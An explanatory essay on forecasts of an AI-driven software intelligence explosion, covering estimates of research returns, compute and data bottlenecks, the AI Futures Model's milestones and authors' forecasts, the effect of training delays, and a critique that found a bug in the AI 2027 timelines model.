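Nobody has observed AI doing all the research at an AI company, so estimates of *r* come from periods when humans did it. Researchers compare how fast the research effort grew with how fast software improved. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in an earlier 2025 paper that the returns could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating after automation. Like Davidson and Houlden, they relied heavily on estimates from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

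Davidson and Houlden began with computer vision, where the data are best, and made five adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run too | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
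| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment alone could determine whether the model predicts an explosion. Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* because experiments with small models suggested multiplying it by about 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and they trusted the experiments more. With the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1 if they had used 1.7, and 1.5 if they had used 2.5.

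They allow for this by drawing *r* from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6 in the simulation, which gives a 58% chance that *r* starts above 1. That figure depends on where they centred the range, so it reflects the adjustments above and isn't independent evidence.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think all such estimates rest on poor data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimate *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates are above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty is large. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. If researchers instead count only the staff and chips of AI companies, they leave out academic research, which has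 probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* by a different method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computation grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold, and its staff grew at a rate of 0.85. They gave computation two-thirds of the weight, which gives a growth rate of about 1.15 for research inputs. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, and dividing that by 1.15 gives an *r* of roughly 0.96, just on the other side of the threshold.

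### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden report their results as the number of years' worth of ordinary AI progress achieved in a shorter time. They assume that software has supplied half of recent progress and chips the other half, so three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
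|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. From a rough comparison, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They think it would take a major change of paradigm for progress to average thirty times today's pace over a year.

The feedback loop affects the one-year results less than you might expect. Three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of starting at least that fast. If software kept its initial speed for a year without accelerating, the chances would be 60% for three years of progress and 17% for ten, almost the same as in the full simulation. The match is partly luck, since some runs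 speed up and others slow down. The four-month results depend more on acceleration. Without it, the chances would be 21% for three years of progress and zero for ten.

So someone who doubts the 57% should look first at the initial speed-up, which is based on surveys of a few researchers and a simple formula. The value of *r* matters more for whether progress will be extremely fast for a short time.

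### The disputed bottlenecks

Sceptics have proposed several obstacles that could slow or stop the loop, and each would change a different part of the equation. The table applies them one at a time to the simple loop with *r* = 2, in which ten doublings otherwise take 6.6 months. Their sizes are illustrative.

| Objection | Change to the loop | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| New models take time to train | One doubling in three goes towards faster training | 8.7 months |
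| Good training data becomes harder to produce | Every doubling takes 50% longer | 9.9 months |
| Experiments limit the top speed | Progress can't exceed twice its initial speed | 12.9 months |
| Some algorithms work only at large scale | *r* falls by half, to 1 | 20 months |
| Chips do two-thirds of the work in research | *r* falls by two-thirds, to 0.67 | 12.5 years |

An objection that lowers *r* can therefore do much more damage than one that delays every step equally.

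**Chips for experiments.** AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computation. Even a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists often describe such a bottleneck with this formula, in which *K* is computation, *L* is labour and both have equal weight:

pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and *K* stays at 1, unlimited labour can raise the pace to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times its current level. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about −0.4 for ρ, from American manufacturing. At that value, AI research without more chips could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024.

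Davidson answers in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates of ρ from factories are a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies by about a factor of two, but in an explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not.

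Fixed chips could limit progress if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, because they allow only a fixed number of those experiments. But the number the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithms should have improved more slowly over that time. This suggests that a shortage of large experiments has not held back past progress, though it doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears only when labour becomes almost free.

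Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, where the bottleneck would have little effect early in an explosion and a large effect later. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

Ho and Whitfill reach a more pessimistic result without assuming a fixed limit on speed. If computation accounts for two-thirds of research input, adding labour alone delivers only a third of the benefit of adding both. This divides *r* by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour accounts for half of the input. Changing only that share in their formula, from a half to a third, would lower their median *r* from 1.2 to 0.8, and the loop would slow down instead of accelerating.

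Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question by experiment. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computation and see how many useful improvements each group finds. They also point out that the usual models count copies of an AI when what most people have in mind is AI that becomes smarter, and that endless copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. (The AI Futures Model deals with this partly by measuring improvements in research taste.)

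If software doubles every week, a company can't spend three months training each new model, but it can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. This makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual, but can't turn an acceleration into a slowdown. Including it changed none of the headline probabilities by more than two percentage points.

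Part of what researchers measure as better software is better training data, and much of that data comes from people. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that this reliance on people will become a problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, but nobody can demonstrate how to do it better than the best human. AI also understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When AI invents a successor to the transformer, no such material will exist for it, so AI may be worse at using the new design than it was at using the transformer.

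Davidson replies that the handicap is about the same at every stage. If each step was going to be shorter than the last, it still will be when every step takes 50% longer. In the equation, *k* falls and *r* doesn't change. This is right if the handicap is constant, but if good data became harder to produce with every generation, *r* would fall too. Davidson's argument against that is mostly that AI can already learn from problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

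How much of past progress came from data therefore matters, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would look less likely if most software progress came from better data. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than model designs did. Patel doesn't find this discouraging, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI systems could presumably do it too.

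Another version of the objection is that AIs that excel at AI research might still be unable to do most other jobs because they lack examples to learn from. Davidson expects them to invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists expect this soon mainly because human learning shows it is possible. Davidson adds that a good learning method usually works outside the field it came from. For example, the method that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. If he is wrong, the software loop could still run, but its effects would take longer to reach the rest of the economy.

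Some of the most important algorithmic advances, including the transformer, help only in large models. A company with a fixed number of chips would have trouble discovering more of them, because they would look useless in small experiments. Forethought treats this as a problem of computation, not data, and Davidson takes it more seriously than the others. If algorithms would improve only half as fast without larger training runs, *r* would fall by half, which he says could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

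Halving the 2025 estimate of 1.2 would give 0.6, but that may count the same problem twice. Davidson and Houlden reduced *r* from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have bigger computers to design algorithms for. They based the size of that cut on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in the one that held ability fixed and every nine months in the other. Nobody outside the AI companies can easily check whether the same ratio holds for today's language models. Tillman and Davidson argue that the companies should publish the data needed to check.

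## How does the AI Futures Model represent its authors' disagreements?

The AI Futures Model covers the path from today's coding assistants to superintelligence, so it gives both a timeline and a takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project released it in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Its authors share one set of equations, but each enters their own numbers, runs the simulation and adjusts the result by judgement. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have published forecasts this way from the start, and Brendan Halstead joined them in August. Their forecasts can differ because of the inputs, the adjustments or both.

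METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and has built a simpler version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. The simpler version produces this date without the full automation of coding or the superhuman research skill that produce the fastest takeoffs in the larger model.

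### Five milestones in three stages

The AI Futures Project uses the same formulas throughout but divides the path into three stages because different things drive progress in each. In the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder (AC), AI takes over coding. In the second, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI catches up with the best humans in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, humans are no longer needed for AI research, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

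| Milestone | What the AI can do | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Match the output of all the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do the coding, and match the taste of a research team whose members are all as good as its best one | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the median | Same as SAR |
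| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, enough to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Half of US AI computing power must be enough for any 10% of those jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans at those jobs by twice the margin by which the best exceed the median professional | None stated |

Under these definitions, the AI is judged as if it were working in the present day, so the standard stays fixed while real workers get better tools. The margins are in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR must be nine above it.

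The model mainly tracks coding and AI research abilities, which it converts into the general abilities that TED-AI and ASI require. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion very rough. Two authors who agree on everything about AI research could still give different dates for ASI if they expect research skill to carry over to other work at different rates.

### When will AI take over coding?

The December version starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The authors extend the trend to the horizon they think an AC would need, then work out how much effective compute that would take. In the rest of the model, effective compute grows with the company's chips, its staff and AI's help with research. The AC arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

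Nobody can measure the horizon an AC needs, although METR can measure the trend. Kokotajlo wondered in December whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years at an 80% success rate. How much this matters depends on the shape of the trend. On an exponential trend, every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time if effective compute grows steadily, whereas on a superexponential trend each doubling is quicker than the last. The authors favour the superexponential because they expect AI eventually to outperform humans on tasks of every length, and an exponential trend would never reach that point.

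Suppose the horizon today is one hour, the next doubling takes five months and a working year has 2,000 hours (the numbers are invented).

| Horizon an AC needs | Exponential trend | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 55 months | 34 months |
| 100 working years | 88 months | 42 months |

The two requirements give dates almost three years apart on the exponential trend, but eight months apart on the superexponential one, so the choice of requirement matters less to someone who accepts the superexponential trend. In December, switching to a pure exponential delayed Kokotajlo's AC date by five years, to 2034. Combining the exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the date forward to 2030.

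Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so heavily on one trend. The people METR had timed on the longer tasks were more skilled than those it had timed on the shorter ones, and longer tasks are exponentially more expensive to build and test. He feared that METR might have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether they were rising rapidly.

The August revision therefore adds two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift (the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at the leading companies) and one based on revenue. For the second, the AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, and then guesses how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Anthropic's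 revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect slower growth soon, so their median estimates of the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year.

Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results. One structural disagreement, over which evidence should determine the date, therefore becomes a disagreement about three weights. All three authors gave the most weight to uplift, because the uplift that corresponds to an AC is easier to estimate than the corresponding time horizon or revenue. However, uplift is harder to measure than time horizon. The three methods gave similar dates.

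### How research taste enters the calculation

Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but its chips limit how many it can run, so further improvements in coding help less and less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it stays valuable even when the company can't run more of them.

The model treats taste as a multiplier. If the best researcher has four times the taste of the median one, they get four times as much progress from each experiment. AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute is multiplied by a given amount. Each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor, so taste grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations.

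In the model, AI replaces any researcher whose taste it surpasses, and the resulting team's taste is averaged. For example, a team of three with taste scores of 1, 2 and 4 has an average of 2.33. An AI with a score of 1.5 replaces only the weakest member and raises the average to 2.5. At a score of 3, it replaces two people and the average is 3.33. Once the AI passes 4, it has replaced everyone, and any further improvement in the AI raises the team's taste by the same proportion. AI can therefore improve for some time with little effect on research before having a large one.

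How long the second stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research despite the shortage of chips. The authors have some evidence about the speed of improvement from how quickly AI moved through the human range on various measures. They also have data for the time-horizon trend and the projections of chips and staff. But the AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. The horizon an AC needs is clearly one of those guesses.

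### Can taste alone cause an explosion?

Once AI does all AI research, better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with still better taste. Meanwhile, further improvements become harder to find. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where the gains from taste outweigh this growing difficulty, so that each doubling of AI's uplift to software research takes less time than the last, without more chips or better coding.

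Two numbers decide the outcome. Let *t* measure how fast taste improves as software becomes more efficient, and *d* how fast further progress becomes harder. Doubling software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^*t* and the research needed for the next proportional improvement by 2^*d*. Each doubling of uplift then takes

2^(*d*/*t* − 1)

times as long as the last. This is the formula from the simple software loop, with *t*/*d* in place of *r*.

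Lifland's median settings in December were 0.248 for *t* and 0.315 for *d*. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore made research about 19% more productive, but the next improvement required about 24% more research. The formula gives 1.2, so each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last and there would be no taste-only singularity. These settings correspond to an *r* of about 0.79.

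Lifland was very unsure of these settings. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before, and in 17% it took less than 70% as long. If the first doubling takes two months, five doublings (a 32-fold increase in uplift) take about 15 months in the median case but five and a half months if each takes 70% as long as the last. The formula leaves out the limits of intelligence, which would eventually slow progress in either case.

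A company without a taste-only singularity can still have a fairly fast takeoff, because the full model adds more chips and better coding. In Lifland's runs, getting from SAR to ASI took as little as a few months, but in some the explosion fizzled out and ASI had to wait for more computing power.

The authors' August settings fall on both sides of the threshold. Lifland set the slope of AI's taste, which governs how fast that taste improves, at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best researcher's taste at 4 times the median, and Halstead put it at 4.35 times. Lifland had raised his two figures from 2.1 and 3.7 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Halstead mentions the evaluation's preliminary finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had about the same research taste as human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

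A rough calculation of the effect of these differences assumes that Lifland's earlier figures produced the December value of *t*, and leaves *d* unchanged for everyone. *t* then rises in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the ratio between the best and median researchers. Each doubling of uplift would take about 7% longer than the last for Lifland, 8% less time for Halstead and 11% less for Kokotajlo. Modest differences in how quickly the authors expect taste to improve are therefore enough to make them disagree about whether AI research would accelerate without more chips.

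### Adjusting the results by judgement

In December, Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his final, "all-things-considered" forecast.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
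| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Most of the change is in the middle row. The model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These contributions take longer to have an effect than software research does, so they matter more over three years than over one. Lifland also thought companies with abundant AI labour would move to research that needs fewer chips. He suspected that, on balance, the model's unknown faults made takeoff look too fast, but he gave this less weight than the omissions.

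He adjusted the AC date in the opposite direction, moving the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model and thought events had justified it.

Kokotajlo left his median of late 2029 unchanged in December but widened the range on both sides. His median and Lifland's were then about two and a half years apart. Roughly one year of that gap came from their different inputs, which produced model results about a year apart. The other year and a half came from Lifland's adjustment, which a comparison of their inputs alone would have missed.

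Kokotajlo also doubted the model's link between an early AC and a fast takeoff. Simulations with an early AC tend to have a fast takeoff, partly because the authors assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding will also improve quickly at research taste. He suggested that a late AC might lead to an even faster takeoff, because companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then. Changing the median of one input wouldn't represent this view, because the view concerns how the inputs and results are correlated.

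Halstead built some of his August adjustments into the simulation results. To allow for AI's help with chip production, he gave each run a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. A 12-year run would then be equally likely to last two, five, ten or 12 years, for an average of 7.25 years. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum of six months, in case real research has unavoidable delays that the model omits. These numbers are still guesses, but readers can see which part of the forecast he changed and by how much.

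### Three forecasts for the Automated Coder

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives each author's final AC forecast as of August 2026. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any slowdown that governments might impose.

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
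| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' 10th-percentile dates for an AC span five months, their medians span 26 months, and their 90th percentiles span 40 years. All three think an AC could arrive very soon, but they disagree far more about how late it might arrive if current trends don't continue.

Some of this comes from how they treated the model's output. Kokotajlo accepted it almost unchanged. He became slightly more confident because the methods agreed, and moved the date forward by a month because progress had been running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because he worried that AI might become technically skilled faster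 than it became trustworthy, so engineers would still have to check its work. Lifland again moved his forecast later for the reasons he had given in December.

Some of the inputs also differ. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time in April from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If ten doublings remained at a constant pace, that difference alone would put their dates five months apart. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, this moves the date about six months earlier. Together with newer data, the changes moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

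The authors have since replaced the August forecasts. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected an SAR, the later milestone, to arrive in 2027.

### Forecasting with three numbers

Much of the August forecast can be approximated from just the current uplift, its growth rate and the uplift that corresponds to an AC. The AI Futures Project works with uplift minus 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no speed-up. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months and that an AC would have an uplift of 20.

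Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19. Its first four doublings bring uplift to 3, 5, 9 and 17, and reaching 20 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Other people's estimates of the inputs give quite different dates. Each row below changes one of Kokotajlo's numbers and keeps the other two.

| Number changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
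|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.7, researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 4.8 | August 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| An AC has an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

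Halving today's value of uplift minus 1 adds one doubling, or five months. Doubling the value that an AC needs has the same effect. The doubling time matters more, because a change in it applies to every doubling still to come. To reach Halstead's median of January 2029 by changing only that number, you would need a doubling time of nearly seven months. For Lifland's January 2030 it would have to be nearly ten. (These aren't their actual inputs, and part of the difference comes from their adjustments.)

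There is little evidence for the doubling time. In surveys, Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another released seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the long-term trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly. Because his input partly reflects Lifland's opinion, the two forecasts are less independent than they look.

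Employees may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always report three times the true value of (uplift − 1), the estimated doubling time is still right, because both ends of the trend are too high by the same factor. But the estimate of today's uplift is too high, and correcting it would add about eight months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. A bigger problem is that the earlier survey figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from that change.

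METR's study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo used 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

The simple calculation keeps the doubling time constant. In the full model, AI's share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI is guaranteed to take over every task eventually. Uplift grows faster than exponentially as that point approaches. The full model also includes changes in the supply of chips and staff, and the extra progress from automating research.

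### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

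The effect is small because software in the AI Futures Model improves through research, and Anthropic's researchers can still look for better algorithms while they wait. When pretraining begins, the new model benefits from everything they have found. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this accumulation an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to delay training itself.

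During those six weeks, the company goes without the new AI's help with research. If the new AI would have made research 6% faster than the current one, going without it for 42 days delays progress by about 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. The 6% is invented, but it shows how a long delay in training can cause a short delay in progress. The August revision of the AI Futures Model made it possible to examine this effect properly, because the model now simulates the training of the leading AI. Earlier versions applied each software improvement without waiting for a training run.

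A waiting period before a company can use a finished model for AI research has a larger effect if the company applies it to every new model. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout takeoff would delay an SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay an SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

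Two outside researchers, Gould and Bostock (2026), got similar results from the same model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research again continues during the wait, using a slightly older AI. The total delay can still be longer than the wait because this handicap returns with each new model. The handicap also grows as progress speeds up, since an AI that is 60 days old is further behind when AI is improving quickly.

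Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was comparing it with the gaps between American AI companies, which are rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay could erase much of such a lead for Anthropic and still barely change the date on which AI becomes dangerous. He also said the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the next model, and an estimate of lost days includes neither benefit.

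The estimate depends on how much researchers can learn without a large training run. If Davidson is right that some important algorithms work only in large models, fewer improvements would accumulate during the wait, and the delay would set progress back by more than two or three days.

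## How much of a forecast comes from the way the model is built?

Lifland's estimate of two or three days would change if the AI Futures Model treated training runs differently, even with the same inputs. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* best shows how much such choices matter, because an outside critic examined its code in detail and its developers then rebuilt it and reported how far each change had moved the forecast date.

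### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project released this model in April 2025. It forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder. The main forecasters were Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who each used their own inputs. The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend in time horizons, at an 80% success rate, in four steps:

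1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes and choose how long the next doubling will take. The central value was 4.5 months.
2. Choose the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to an exponential and to a superexponential on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a little weight to something slower.
3. Find when the horizon reaches the length an SC would need (1.5 months for Jurkovic, ten years for Lifland), and add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
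4. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with research along the way.

On the superexponential curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months, where 45 is 4.5 divided by 0.1. The total stays below 45 months however many doublings an SC needs, and at 45 months the horizon becomes infinite. The table shows the basic extrapolation, assuming 2,000 hours in a working year and leaving out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help.

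| Horizon at the start | Horizon an SC needs | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model. One complaint was about behaviour like that in the bottom row. It seems absurd that cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays an SC by only eight months on the superexponential curve.

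The authors replied that this test is unfair because the time a doubling takes depends on how capable AI already is. They argued that an AI with a tiny horizon would be on an earlier and slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With that correction, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

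That answers the point about nanoseconds, but the top two rows are still a problem. Lifland thought an SC needed a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic did, yet on this curve the difference moves the date by only eight months. The date therefore depends mostly on the curve.

titotal also found little reason to prefer this particular curve. The authors dropped one of their original arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them. A shrinking delay would make recent progress look faster than it really was, so it counted against them if anything. But they stood by the general shape, and said they should have given it more than the original 45% weight.

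The authors relied mainly on their expectation that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which means an infinite horizon. titotal doubted that horizons should reach infinity and pointed out that today's AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than long ones.

The disagreement was partly about a definition. A task's length is measured by how long a human takes to do it, not by how many steps it has. Suppose a human coder has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task, and an AI of equal skill can make 100 independent attempts in the same period. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), so the AI passes the 80% mark if it can tell which attempt worked. This example makes an infinite horizon seem less strange, but it doesn't show whether doublings start getting easier at horizons of hours or of years. Lifland guessed weeks to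 months from his own coding, and his rough estimates implied that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple.

Running the model backwards gave titotal a stronger criticism. For 2022, the model implied that AI made research about 40% slower than it would have been without AI. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

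The authors traced this to a bug. The code estimated how much AI would speed up research between the present, when the multiplier was about 1.1, and the arrival of an SC, when Lifland thought it would be 8.5. It raised the multiplier by a constant percentage at each step, which puts it below 1 if you go back far enough. Lifland had meant to raise the multiplier minus 1 by a constant percentage. At the halfway point, the published code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median arrival date of an SC by nine months.

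The fix also made the superexponential curve fit METR's older data much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The authors attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they hadn't run the test before publishing.

Even a good fit would have proved little. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. By 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed with this part of the critique. They gave mixed answers to several smaller points:

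| titotal's criticism | The authors' reply |
|---|---|
| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | Conceded. It was a simplified curve, and they later found a bug in that too |
| The second method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves | They said the curve had informed those dates and defended the use of judgement, but mostly agreed that the step was pointless and dropped it |
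| The starting horizon had no uncertainty attached | Possibly a fault, but with little effect |
| The model had too many inputs for so few data points | Simpler is better, other things being equal, but they would have to allow for any omitted factor by intuition |

Fixes prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, together moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors rejected titotal's verdict that the model was "bad", and a 30% chance is still enough to take 2027 seriously. But readers could not have detected the bug from the original spread of dates, because every run of the simulation contained it.

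### Where five years came from

The December 2025 rebuild moved the date further. With Lifland's median inputs and a superexponential trend, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for an SC, and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about the horizon trend | 1 year |
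| Less help from AI before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Limited computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item came from adding diminishing returns, which the old model had left out by mistake. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In models like Davidson's, growth speeds up only temporarily. If research effort was already growing steadily and AI permanently doubles it, cumulative research ends up at twice what it would have been. With an *r* of 1, software therefore ends up one doubling ahead and returns to its old growth rate. The rest of the two years came from smaller estimates of how much pre-SC systems help, and the bug that titotal exposed explains about half of that reduction.

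Very little of the five-year change came from new evidence about AI. Horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted, which accounts for about 0.6 of the five years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Davidson's 2023 model already included diminishing returns and a role for experimental computing power, so before publishing *AI 2027*, the project could in principle have made the changes that account for three of the five years.

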